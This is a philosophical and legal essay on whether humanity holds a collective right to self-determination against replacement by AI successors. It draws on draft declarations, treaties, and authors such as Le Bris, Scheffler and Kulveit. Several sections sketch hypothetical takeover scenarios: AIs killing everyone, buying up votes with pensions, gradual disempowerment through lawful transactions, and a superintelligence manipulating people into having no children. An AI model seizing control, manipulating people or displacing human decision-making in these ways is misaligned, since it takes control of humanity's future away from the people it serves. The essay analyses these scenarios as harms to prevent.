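A French proposal about the environment comes closer than any other text to stating humanity's right to self-determination. In 2014 President François Hollande suggested that, after the rights of persons, it was time to lay the basis for the rights of humankind. He commissioned a draft from Corinne Lepage, a lawyer and former environment minister, who delivered it in September 2015 and presented it at the Paris climate conference that winter. Hollande sent it to the UN Secretary-General in April 2016. English versions call it the draft Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mankind or of Humankind. It contains four principles, six rights and six duties.

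Under Article 10, humankind has "the freedom of choice to determine its own fate". Its collective choices must take the long term into account, including the natural cycles of humanity and nature. This right resembles the self-determination of peoples but has no equivalent of the ban on foreign rule. The drafters were thinking of a humanity that might ruin its own planet and were mainly concerned with how it chooses. A successionist could cite Article 10 to argue that humankind is free to choose AI successors as its fate.

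Other articles would restrict that choice. Article 3 sets out the principle of the "continuity of the existence" of humankind, which calls for prudence and for all necessary measures against serious or irreversible consequences that could outlast a generation. Extinction would plainly go against this principle. Article 4 forbids measures that excessively reduce the resources and choices of future generations. An irreversible handover to AI would be hard to reconcile with that article, since it would leave later generations with almost no political choices. But continued existence is one of the four principles and is not among the six rights. If the declaration became law as it stands, humankind would have rights to a healthy environment and to peace, but no explicit right to survive.

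Article 14 gives present generations a duty to guide scientific and technical progress towards preserving humans and other species and protecting their health. Its only examples concern biological and genetic resources, but the wording is broad enough to cover AI. An AI that cured diseases and took over every government might comply with Article 14, because the article protects people's lives and health but does not mention their control over events. Le Bris, who helped to draft the declaration, says that no right corresponds to this duty. If so, people who developed AI recklessly would breach a duty without infringing any right of humankind.

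So only Article 10 gives humankind a right that bears directly on succession, and it is also the vaguest of these provisions.

#### Why these are not human rights

In *Le moment de la Déclaration universelle des droits de l’humanité est venu* (2018), Lepage presents the declaration as an attempt to conceive a new generation of rights, which environmental problems have made necessary. Le Bris thinks the idea of generations of human rights obscures who holds the rights and what they are rights to. In her view, the rights of humankind are a separate category, held by humankind itself, whereas individuals hold human rights because they are human.

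It follows that the rights of humankind extend to future generations as well as the living, whereas a human right such as freedom of expression protects someone living now. The rights of humankind also protect an interest that nobody can divide into individual shares, so they concern all human beings but belong to none of them in particular. Le Bris sees humankind as so unified that she denies future generations any separate rights. On her view, once they become the present generation, they could not bring claims against their predecessors as if the two were separate right-holders. Feinberg, by contrast, holds that future people will have claims of their own.

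Le Bris describes humankind as an autonomous entity, which matches the corporate conception of a group right. But she also insists that humankind is no more important than its members, which fits the collective conception better. She can combine the two in a legal argument because the law can treat a group as a separate person without supposing that it has moral standing of its own, as it does with companies. Anyone making a moral argument for humanity's right still has to choose between them.

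Her best argument for the new category is practical. In 2005 the Inuit complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that US greenhouse gas emissions were violating their rights. The commission dismissed the complaint because it did not show how the alleged facts would amount to a violation. If humankind held the right, Le Bris argues, people complaining on its behalf would not each have to prove that they had suffered harm. That would help against a gradual, comfortable loss of control to AI, where it might be impossible to find an individual victim.

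Individual rights can sometimes protect humankind too. Le Bris cites the Dutch Urgenda case, in which a foundation and 886 people sued their government over its climate policy and won in the first court in 2015. She finds support in that court's reliance on a duty of care for the environment and mankind. But when the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in 2019, it relied on individuals' rights to life and to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

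#### The "ghost" holder

Le Bris reports that critics have called humankind a "ghost" holder of rights, a legal fiction that lawyers use to protect certain values or pass on certain goods. Some also fear that governments would invoke the rights of an abstract species to restrict the freedom of real people.

Le Bris replies that legal personality is largely a fiction. Lawmakers have given it to companies to help markets work and to associations to defend shared interests, so they could give it to humankind too. This is right, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. A company has directors who can make decisions and shareholders who can sue them, whereas Le Bris describes humankind as a passive subject that has rights but, except in the case of the seabed, no means of exercising them. She also says that declaring humankind a legal person would be mostly symbolic unless it acquired a real capacity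 to act. Lepage's team offered legal personality only as an optional extra.

Until such a capacity exists, states would act for humankind while also acting for themselves. Le Bris takes this idea of a double role from the French jurist Georges Scelle. She admits that states torn between national interests and those of the human race may hesitate to go to court, or do so selectively. If a government's own companies led the world in AI, it would be an unreliable guardian of humankind's right against AI succession. (Whether anyone could speak for humanity with better authority is a question of principle that the law leaves open.)

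Le Bris wants courts to weigh the rights of humankind against human rights case by case, without ranking either above the other. Courts would ask whether a restriction on individual freedom was necessary and proportionate, as they already do when free speech conflicts with privacy. This makes the danger to that freedom manageable in countries with independent courts, but offers little protection elsewhere.

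The declaration identifies who owes the duties better than the law of peoples does. States have the main responsibility, but the preamble also names international organisations, local authorities, companies (including multinationals) and individuals. Le Bris explains that the drafters mostly preferred the word "duty" to "obligation" to include those whom international law does not directly bind. An AI developer would therefore have a duty under the declaration, but no court could enforce it.

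#### Its status today

The declaration is still a proposal. The Association des Amis de la Déclaration des droits de l'Humanité's *La Déclaration Universelle des Droits de l'Humanité* (2025), the programme for a conference at the UN's Geneva offices, states that supporters hope states will adopt the declaration, which would not bind them. The programme lists cities, trade unions, companies, universities and campaigning organisations among the signatories and supporters, and includes an AI expert on a panel covering topics such as security, health and scientific progress. Two Masonic organisations, one Swiss and one African, announced that they had signed around the time of the conference, according to Nos Colonnes' *Two Masonic Obediences have signed the Universal Declaration of Humankind Rights*. This support is evidence that the idea appeals to many different groups, but signatures from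 cities or Masonic organisations do not create international law.

### Future generations, genocide and the species

States came closer to protecting humankind's existence in 1997, when UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future generations. Under the declaration, present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" (Article 3). They should also make every effort to ensure that future generations have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems (Article 2). Scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species (Article 6).

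Together, these articles cover both loss of existence and loss of control. Unlike the French draft, they come from governments, but they are not binding and do not create rights. Experts who met in Tenerife in 1994 had drafted a declaration of the human rights of future generations, but the governments that adopted the 1997 text chose the word "responsibilities" instead. A responsibility to preserve humankind need not be owed to humankind, just as a responsibility to preserve old paintings is not owed to the paintings.

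A group of legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations in 2023. The experts argue that human rights law has no time limit, so states must already respect the rights of people who will exist later, including the right to self-determination. No state is bound to accept this interpretation. The rights belong to future persons, groups and peoples, so the Principles more directly support a future Kenyan people's claim to govern itself than any claim of humankind. The experts also state that the Principles give embryos and foetuses no right to be born and oblige nobody to have children. Humanity could therefore choose to end without violating the Principles, which agrees with Feinberg's view of the world that converts to an ascetic religion.

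The Genocide Convention of 1948, a binding treaty, protects the existence of some groups. It forbids certain acts, including killing and preventing births, when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Humanity is not on this list. The drafters deliberately left out political and other groups, which a General Assembly resolution of 1946 had mentioned.

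The Genocide Convention does not list humanity among the groups it protects, and genocide requires intent to destroy a listed group as such. If AI successors killed everybody in order to use the earth's surface for solar panels, they would destroy every nation and religion, but they would not be trying to destroy Poles as Poles or Buddhists as Buddhists. They would be guilty of mass murder but arguably not of genocide. The convention also provides only for the punishment of persons, and AIs are not persons in law. Nor would it apply if humans dwindled because they preferred the company of AIs, or if they lived on comfortably without power.

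In 2002 the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty to protect the human species. It would require states to ban reproductive cloning and the use of embryos with deliberately altered inheritable genes to start a pregnancy. They feared that such techniques could eventually produce a new, "posthuman" species. The posthumans might regard ordinary humans as inferior and enslave or kill them, or humans might attack first out of fear. They also argued that because altering the human species concerns everyone, only a body representing everyone on the planet may decide to do it, not a scientist or company.

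States never adopted this treaty, although a 1997 European convention on biomedicine binds about thirty countries to a similar ban on inheritable genetic changes. The treaty would not cover AI successors, because building a separate AI does not alter anybody's genes, but its reasoning does apply to them. If changing the species is a decision for all of humanity, replacing it surely is too. This argument does not depend on the prediction of war between humans and posthumans, which is speculative. Without that prediction, though, the case for a complete ban is weaker, because a representative world body might one day approve the change.

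### How far the comparison with peoples reaches

The best way to defend humanity's right in court today would be to rely on the rights of peoples. Resolution 1514 condemns subjecting peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". The drafters meant foreign states, but the wording does not require the alien ruler to be a state or even human. If AIs took over Kenya, the Kenyan people could argue that its existing right to self-determination had been infringed, and every other state would have a duty not to assist the takeover. If AIs took over everywhere, each people could make the same argument. This reading is a reconstruction that no court has considered.

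The argument is harder to make for humanity as a single people. Article 1 of the covenants refers to "all peoples" in the plural, and for half a century states have treated the right as one that some human beings hold against others. A judge who extended it to humanity would be making new law. The law of peoples still illustrates how states might reason. They have decided that a people need not be ready for self-government to be entitled to it, that consent from a subordinate government is suspect, and that everybody has an interest in the right being respected. None of these rules depends on the ruler being human, but states adopted them after long experience of empires and have had no comparable experience of rule by AI.

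AI successors could also control the law itself, a difficulty that peoples never faced. When Indonesia ruled East Timor, the law of self-determination remained outside Indonesia's control, and the Timorese could appeal to it until circumstances changed. Kolt expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as be subject to it. Chesterman warns that humans may one day lose the power to decide who counts as a legal person. After a complete succession, AI successors could repeal humanity's right or interpret it so narrowly that it had no effect, and no foreign government would be left to object. A legal right would therefore have to work mainly before succession, by restraining the humans who might bring it about.

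In November 2026, Andy Burnham told a British parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

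Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

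For now this is one government's proposal. Even if the G20 agreed to it, the compact would probably be a political commitment rather than a treaty, and most of the world's states have no seat of their own in the G20. The proposal also does not mention a right of humanity. Burnham says AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which would place control with governments, including some unelected ones.

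If states took the word "always" literally, Burnham's principle would go further than self-determination does. A people may freely choose to join another state and permanently give up its independence. The principle has no such exception, so humans could not hand over control even if all of them wanted to. The principle would then be less like a right that humanity could waive than like a duty of each generation to keep control.

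## What a collective right adds to individual rights

A promise never to hand control to AI would protect people who already have individual rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone rights to life and liberty, and a right to take part in the government of their country. If these rights already forbid every kind of AI succession that should be forbidden, nobody would ever need to appeal to humanity's collective right, even if it exists.

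One way to test whether a collective right adds anything to individual rights is to describe a succession, set aside every infringement of an individual right, and ask whether anyone still has a complaint. The four cases below are ordered from the one that individual rights cover most to the one they cover least.

| Case | What happens | Individual rights infringed |
|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover | AIs seize power and kill people | Life, liberty and political participation |
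| Comfortable takeover | AIs seize power and keep people comfortable without a say | Political participation and, on some views, freedom from domination |
| Gradual disempowerment | Control passes to AIs through lawful transactions | Apparently none |
| Childless ending | The last humans freely have no children, and AIs carry on | None |

Even if replacing humanity with AI successors violated no individual rights, it might still be a bad outcome that people have reason to prevent, without wronging anybody.

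### Violent takeover

If AIs killed all eight billion people, they would infringe eight billion rights to life. Many people think this doesn't fully explain why that would be so terrible. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that others will outlive them.

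The philosopher Émile Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process makes people suffer or die early. Further-loss views add that Being Extinct is also bad, for example because the world contains no happy people or because nobody will ever finish science. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but thinks the process could involve a special kind of despair, because people couldn't comfort one another, as they can in other disasters, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

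Only the process of going extinct has victims. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death to people who already exist, and traumatise them. She thinks only the last two count, because people who are never born have no point of view from which to reject a principle, and neither does civilisation. On her account, then, only individuals have claims against those who would cause extinction. On further-loss views, extinction involves an additional loss, but that loss alone does not establish a right.

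A collective right adds little to the case against killing everyone, but it may add more to the case against risking it. Suppose an AI developer runs an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Each person faces roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles, and people impose risks of that size on each other all the time. Now suppose a food company uses an additive that gives each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of death. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, about eight thousand. Someone who thinks the developer's gamble is worse therefore cannot explain why by appealing to each person's right not to face such a risk. They could appeal to an interest that people share in not all dying at once, or simply to what would be lost in addition to the individual lives if everyone died.

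### Comfortable takeover

Suppose that AIs overthrow every government, provide everyone with a good home and excellent medicine, and hold no elections. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three ways that Bales says AIs could disempower people. They could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The AIs in this example dominate and disenfranchise people, but leave them able to get most of what they want.

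This takeover already violates individual rights. Every adult loses the right to take part in government, and everyone becomes subject to the AIs' will, which republican philosophers like Pettit consider a wrong to each person. A sceptic about the collective right could reasonably conclude that these individual wrongs are enough to explain why the takeover is wrong.

But suppose the AIs try to meet these complaints one person at a time. They offer everyone a large pension in return for giving up the vote, and all but a few thousand people freely accept. Those who refuse keep their votes and elect a parliament that controls nothing. Nobody has lost their vote without agreeing, but those who refused can still object that their neighbours sold something they had no authority to sell, just as a household can sell its flat but not the shared garden.

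The sceptic might answer that nobody can validly sell a political right, and most democracies do make it a crime to buy votes. But one of the main reasons for the ban is that a sold vote affects all the other citizens, who have a stake in how each person votes. Their stake is hard to explain if each voter's right concerns only that voter.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control helps identify what the pensioners sold. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they think it exists at different levels. A pensioner who decides to move to Lisbon and learn the cello has plenty of control over her own life. But humanity has much less control over its future if its members can no longer choose or change goals for the world together. A group can therefore lose control while most of its members keep control of their daily lives. Chin and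 colleagues define control, not a right to it, so this shows only that a collective right would have something to protect.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them fairly content, and it can't do much if the clerks refuse to carry out its orders.

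AI could weaken both kinds of influence. An insurance company might replace its claims staff with AIs that are cheaper and make fewer mistakes, and its rivals would have to do the same or lose customers. As this happened across the economy, people would earn a smaller share of income, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used AIs as police and officials would have less reason to listen to citizens. In culture, AIs could produce most of what people read and watch, and ideas might spread because they suited AIs, whether or not they were good for people. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, such as apps that keep users scrolling all night, and AIs could pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.

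Each change could then speed up the others. Rich AI-run companies might lobby for laws that favoured them, and a culture shaped by AIs might make objections to those laws seem quaint. Humans could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence what happened. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans have a shrinking share of power but may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen without any planning by the AIs.

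Absolute disempowerment threatens individual rights to food and shelter. Relative disempowerment is much harder to describe as a violation of anyone's rights, because it can happen without anyone doing something that another person could sue them for. An insurance company is free to replace staff with software, and the staff get notice and severance pay. Viewers watch what they like, and a freely elected legislature passes the laws.

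The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights protects the right to vote in genuine elections, and a defender of individual rights could reply that an election is not genuine if it decides nothing. But "genuine" more naturally means that people can vote freely and officials count the votes honestly. If a town's only factory closes, the council has less money and fewer decisions to make, but nobody has infringed the townspeople's right to elect it.

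One could also conclude that nobody is wronged and that the outcome is a misfortune, like a river changing course and ruining a harbour. This view is consistent, but hard to accept if governments saw what was happening and could have stopped it.

A collective right fits the case more naturally. If people jointly have a right to keep the future open to human decision, governments may have a duty to protect it, just as a city might owe its pedestrians walkways even if no single driver has wronged them. Governments infringe the right if they let purchases like the insurance company's software accumulate until nobody can reverse the result, even though the company doesn't infringe it by buying the software. This rights-based argument is a reconstruction, because Kulveit and colleagues present disempowerment as a catastrophe to prevent and don't appeal to a right of humanity.

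Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which humans quietly lose control include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. How people respond to AI depends partly on what they think it is doing to them, and they can organise against it. Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AIs and others to resist because they feel pushed. He points out that societies have never just passively accepted inventions.

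If Jedlička is right, the AIs' owners would face strikes, boycotts and demands for bans, and would have to give way or suppress the opposition. Suppression would infringe individual rights to speak and assemble, so gradual disempowerment would start to look like a takeover. Such opposition makes purely lawful disempowerment less likely, but it also makes the collective right more useful, since the protesters would need to explain why anyone may stop an insurance company from buying software it is otherwise entitled to buy. The company could truthfully say it has taken nothing from any of them. The protesters' best answer might be that they and everyone else jointly have a right to a future that humans can still change.

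### Childless ending

If humanity ends because people stop having children, the case resembles Feinberg's story of a world that converts to an ascetic religion, except that AIs look after the last humans and carry on after them. Nobody has killed, ruled or cheated anyone, so if something is wrong with this ending, individual rights don't explain it.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Most people would care about this even though they wouldn't live to see it. Scheffler thinks many would also lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher will happily work towards a cure that may come only after her death, but she might see little point in continuing if everyone else would die soon after her. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival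 of others matters more to people than their own, because much of what they care about depends on others living on.

People die early in that story, so Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife* also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans become infertile. Everybody can live out their life, yet Scheffler still expects apathy and despair. The last people in the childless ending differ because they chose it. Some might also find it enough that AIs would read their books or finish their research. Scheffler writes about human successors, but not every project he describes obviously needs them.

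Even where people depend on later generations, this does not give them a right to have any. My life may go much worse if nobody comes after me, but that doesn't give my neighbour a duty to have a child. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. If those people no longer have projects that need successors, these reasons disappear.

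Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, likewise bases some of the strongest reasons to care about humanity's future on what people already value, not on a duty to promote the good. One of his reasons comes closer to a right than the others. Later generations depend on present people for their existence and well-being, and present people depend on later generations for much of the value of their activities. Scheffler thinks this resembles the relationship between people who do each other favours, and such people can owe each other something. In the childless ending, though, there are no later people for anyone to owe.

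Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who reviewed the book, doubts that it offers an independent account of why future generations matter. She says it would be "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of possible lives mainly because doing so makes one's own life feel more worthwhile. People who love humanity care about its future, but that doesn't show that they should. If she is right, a generation that has stopped caring about humanity's future would find little reason in the book to start again.

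In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response. He contrasts this with the view that people should keep humanity going to create as many happy lives as possible. On his account, the last generation would have a reason to sustain humanity even if nobody wanted to.

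Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, identifies a problem with Frick's comparison of humanity to other valuable things. People can respect the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, but humanity, like a forest, survives only if new members replace the old ones. A reason to preserve humanity therefore has to be a reason for somebody to have children. That reason could be real without being a duty, and any duty might fall on nobody in particular. Either way, humanity would have no claim against a woman who preferred not to be a mother. Frick's argument, like Scheffler's, therefore supports a reason to avoid extinction but not a right.

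Torres adds a more sinister version, in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that it is wrong to have children. An equivalence theorist would have no objection if the AI used honest arguments and people made up their own minds. If it manipulated them, each person could complain about that individually. A collective right might still add something between these extremes. A foreign government that drowned out every other voice in a country's referendum could interfere with that people's choice even if each of its advertisements was true. But without any such interference, a right to decide humanity's future does not condemn humans for deciding to end it. (Whether one generation may decide this for all later ones is a question about its authority.)

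### The case for doing without the collective right

A reductionist agrees with Griffin that supposed group rights are either individual rights or not rights at all. The following argument is a reconstruction that applies this view to humanity's right to self-determination.

She can ask whether whatever remains after the subtraction makes somebody's life worse, badly enough to give others a duty. If it does, that person has a right that was missing from the original list of individual rights. Otherwise nobody has a right, however sad the outcome. She could therefore condemn gradual disempowerment by adding an individual right to live in a society that humans can still steer. She could also agree with Scheffler and Frick that people in the childless ending had reasons to go on, and say that nothing more needs explaining.

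Adding to the list of individual rights is legitimate. People have often discovered that old rights have new implications, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in the Urgenda climate case. The court protected a stable climate, which is a shared good, without needing a right of humanity.

The reductionist also has a reason to distrust a collective right. Finneron-Burns argues that humanity is separate from the individuals who make it up, so its good can conflict with theirs. For example, drastic cuts to carbon emissions might help humanity last longer but make living people suffer. Someone could likewise invoke humanity's right to justify pressuring women into having children, or keeping a medicine from patients because AIs had invented it. If individual rights already do everything useful, a collective right adds only these dangers.

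Contractualists have a further argument against a collective right. They usually compare individuals' objections to a principle one at a time, so many people's small objections cannot together outweigh one person's large one. But Raz's account of collective rights relies on adding many people's interests together. A thousand people's mild preference for a human postal service should not defeat one patient's need for an AI surgeon, and a contractualist may suspect that the case for humanity's right similarly combines many weak interests to override stronger individual ones.

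### Shares in a common good

The reductionist adds a new right to her list. If each of the world's eight billion people held this right separately, any one of them could veto even a short, reversible trial of AI government that everyone else had voted for.

The reductionist could retreat to a weaker right, an equal share in deciding how humans steer. This gives nobody a veto, but it also doesn't protect people from gradual disempowerment, because their shares can stay equal while humans lose the ability to steer. Suppose the twelve households each have one vote on how to use the garden, and a developer takes the garden from them. They can still meet and cast one vote each, but they have lost the garden, which none of them had a separate right to keep.

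People therefore need a right to keep having something to decide, and it makes most sense for them to hold this right together. This collective view is consistent with the reductionist's claims that only individuals matter and that each of them suffers the loss.

This conception also helps with the dangers she fears. Under it, nobody could use the collective right to sacrifice people to an entity called Humanity, and individual rights could stop a majority from using it to force women to have children or to withhold medicine.

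The contractualist argument is harder to answer. A defender of the collective right might say that objections need not be added up, because each person has a serious objection of her own to a principle that lets others permanently remove all human influence over the future. That nearly concedes the reductionist's point, since one person's objection would then be enough, though only to reject the principle. The best replacement might be a principle under which people decide together, and she could not enforce that against everyone else by herself. Contractualists could therefore start from individual objections and still arrive at a jointly held right. But if they refuse to let numbers count at all, they cannot also accept Raz's argument for that right.

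This disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice. If the rights are individual, AI successors could settle with people separately, as they did by offering pensions, until they owed nobody anything, whereas no number of private settlements would satisfy a right that people hold jointly.

Traditions are another good that people can hold only together. Scheffler calls them collaborative enterprises that preserve what people value beyond the lifespan of any person or generation. Nobody could carry on English common law alone, because it consists of judges and lawyers arguing over centuries about how to apply earlier decisions. If AIs took over the courts and decided every case more fairly, the law would continue, but people would no longer be developing it. The lawyers would jointly have lost something, even if each had found a better-paid job.

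Belonging to a tradition doesn't give people a right to successors. The last two speakers of a language can fairly object if a government forbids them to teach it, but they can't demand that anyone learn it. Goods of this kind can support a right against people or AIs who would take them away, but not against a generation that lets them end. This is another reason to think that nobody infringes a right in the childless ending.

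A right against gradual disempowerment would also restrict companies and customers whose individual transactions wrong nobody, and officials would have to decide when the restrictions should begin. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no moment when people visibly lose control, so a government that waited for an obvious infringement would probably act too late. According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other things, estimating how disempowered people have become and preventing AIs from gaining excessive influence. If humanity has this right, governments may have a duty to take such measures while most people still feel in charge.

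## Whether AI successors could belong to humanity or hold a rival right

When children take over the world from their parents, they don't replace humanity, because they are part of it. If AI successors were part of humanity too, AI succession might be just another change of generation. If they weren't, they might still have a right to govern themselves that competed with humanity's.

### Who "we" are

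People who warn that AI could kill us all rarely explain who "us" includes. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that the answer depends on what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, while according to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that the organism supports. If machines keep a patient alive after she has permanently lost her memory and consciousness, she still exists according to animalism but not according to the psychological approach.

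Some writers on existential risk (the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential) want "humanity" to cover more than the present species. Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Greaves would not be concerned if people had merely evolved into a different species. These writers need a definition that includes humanity's descendants but excludes dangerous AIs. Sauchelli considers one that covers *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms suitably related to it, for example by ancestry or by the ability to appreciate and develop human culture.

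Animalism excludes ordinary AIs from humanity, but it also excludes people who turn into machines. Suppose the environment became so hostile that people could survive only by gradually replacing everything except part of their brains with artificial material. An animalist would have to call this extinction, even if the same people carried on with their lives and relationships. Anyone who disagrees should prefer the psychological approach, but that approach implies new existential dangers. If memory is essential to us, an event that erased everyone's memories would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone's body survived.

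The psychological approach may also include AIs, if minds can run on any suitable hardware. Sauchelli accepts that conscious AIs with continuous memories and plans might then be some of us, so we would not necessarily be extinct if only they survived. But Sauchelli is not convinced that the right kind of consciousness can exist without biology, and so doubts that any present AI qualifies.

These theories explain what an individual is, whereas a right to self-determination depends on who belongs to a group. A Brazilian who becomes a Kenyan citizen joins another people without becoming another kind of being. Creatures on a distant planet could have minds just like ours without sharing in humanity's right.

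### Children of our minds

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AIs could belong to humanity as its offspring. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would learn to maintain and improve themselves, and that human culture could then pass between generations of machines without human genes. In *Robot* (1999), he described machines as "children of our minds" that would grow from us, learn our skills and share our values.

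Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner party. The host marvelled that the guests belonged to the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes how uploading might work. A computer simulates a small clump of a patient's neurons, and the patient presses a button to compare the simulation with the original. If there is no difference, the simulation permanently replaces the clump. By the end of the operation, the whole mind is in a machine, and the patient has never lost a train of thought. A world of uploads might therefore contain people who were alive before, whereas mind children would all be new people.

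Moravec was inconsistent about what humanity would owe its robot descendants. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that humanity would either have produced "a worthy successor" or have transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. But in the same essay, humans live on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies, and only humans can vote. Moravec saw little reason for qualms about keeping even far superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since a robot could be built to enjoy it. This is hard to reconcile with calling robots successors, because equipment can't inherit anything and members of the human family should have some say.

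Being someone's child doesn't entitle anyone to take over early, either. A son who has his healthy mother declared incompetent and moves into her house wrongs her.

### Four candidates for membership

The table tests five criteria of membership on four beings. The first is a woman whose genes scientists have altered so much that she could not have children with anyone alive today. The second is a man who has uploaded his mind. The third is an AI that a family in Lisbon has brought up. It speaks Portuguese, worries about its grandmother and supports Benfica. The fourth is an AI that learned from the same books but wants only to calculate more digits of pi. The verdicts are a reconstruction.

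| Criterion | Gene-edited woman | Uploaded man | Lisbon AI | Pi AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Yes | Yes, he had human parents | Only in the sense that humans made it | Only in the sense that humans made it |
| Biology | Yes, if related species count | No | No | No |
| Psychological continuity with a human being | Yes, within her own life | Yes | No | No |
| Shared culture | Yes | Yes | Yes | It knows the culture but doesn't care about it |
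| Mutual recognition | Probably | Possibly | Possibly | No |

A descent test excludes both the pi AI and the Lisbon AI if it requires human ancestors, and includes both if it only requires having been made by humans. Lavazza and Vilaça come close to accepting the looser version. They suggest that a superintelligence that replaced all biological people would be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it, though it might not be the successor people would have wanted. They compare it to Cain, who killed Abel and had both good and bad descendants. But Abel had a complaint against Cain even though they were brothers, so a successor's kinship with humanity would not by itself remove humanity's complaint about being replaced.

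A biological definition of humanity draws the clearest line between members and non-members. It implies that humanity would end if everyone uploaded, even if they all did so freely and were delighted with the result. But it is hard to see why biology should matter to a right based on people's interest in having a say. Losing a biological body is a poor reason to exclude someone who voted before uploading and wants to vote again.

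Psychological continuity explains why the uploaded man might still belong to humanity, but it can't be the only basis for membership, because no baby's mind continues an earlier person's. If either continuity or descent is enough, mass uploading would not replace humanity, but leaving the world to the Lisbon AI and others like it would.

A world of such AIs would continue humanity if shared culture were enough. But culture can't be a requirement for everyone, because the people of North Sentinel Island, who refuse almost all contact with outsiders, are as human as anybody in Lisbon. Culture is also easy to imitate. The pi AI might write a better essay on Portuguese poetry than the Lisbon AI, and it might pretend to love the poems to get more computers.

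Recognition can't be a requirement for people who are born human, but it works well for newcomers. An adopted child becomes a full member of a family without sharing its genes, and countries naturalise foreigners. If humans freely accepted certain AIs as their own, those AIs might share in humanity's right without having replaced anyone. This criterion suits a right to self-determination best, because self-governing peoples usually have some say over who joins them. But persuasive AIs might win acceptance by manipulation, and people might reject less charming AIs that have a better claim.

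Even if AI successors were full members of humanity, they would not be entitled to rule it, just as being human would not entitle a dictator to conquer the world. Membership therefore matters more to whether humanity still exists than to whether it still controls its future. If the last biological humans left behind uploads and adopted AIs, humanity might not have ended. But if these successors had first deprived everyone else of a say, they would have infringed the right of a group they belonged to.

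### Attachment to one's own kind

Some opponents of succession prefer their own kind, as people prefer their own families, without trying to prove that humans are more valuable than AIs. A mother would refuse to let anyone sterilise her children to make way for smarter and kinder people, and she needs no theory of value to do so. On this view, humanity may change enormously, as long as each generation comes from the last and endorses the change, and nobody pushes anyone aside. Even uploaded descendants might qualify if they lived full lives of their own. In the example of llamas replacing chimps, the chimps had no such line of descendants.

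Attachment to humanity resembles feelings that people have used to defend racism, so it matters what this attachment can justify. A father may leave his house to his daughter instead of a more deserving stranger, but he may not take the stranger's house for her. Attachment to humanity could likewise justify declining to build AI successors or to leave them the world, but not mistreating AIs that already exist.

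In discussing extinction, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because people may care whether human bodies continue to exist. Sauchelli replies that policy shouldn't be based on such biological kinship without a good reason why it matters. This standard may be too strict, since few parents could justify loving their own children to a stranger. But a reasonable preference doesn't by itself create a duty for other people. To support a right, a defender would also have to argue that billions of people share this preference and have an interest in being able to act on it together.

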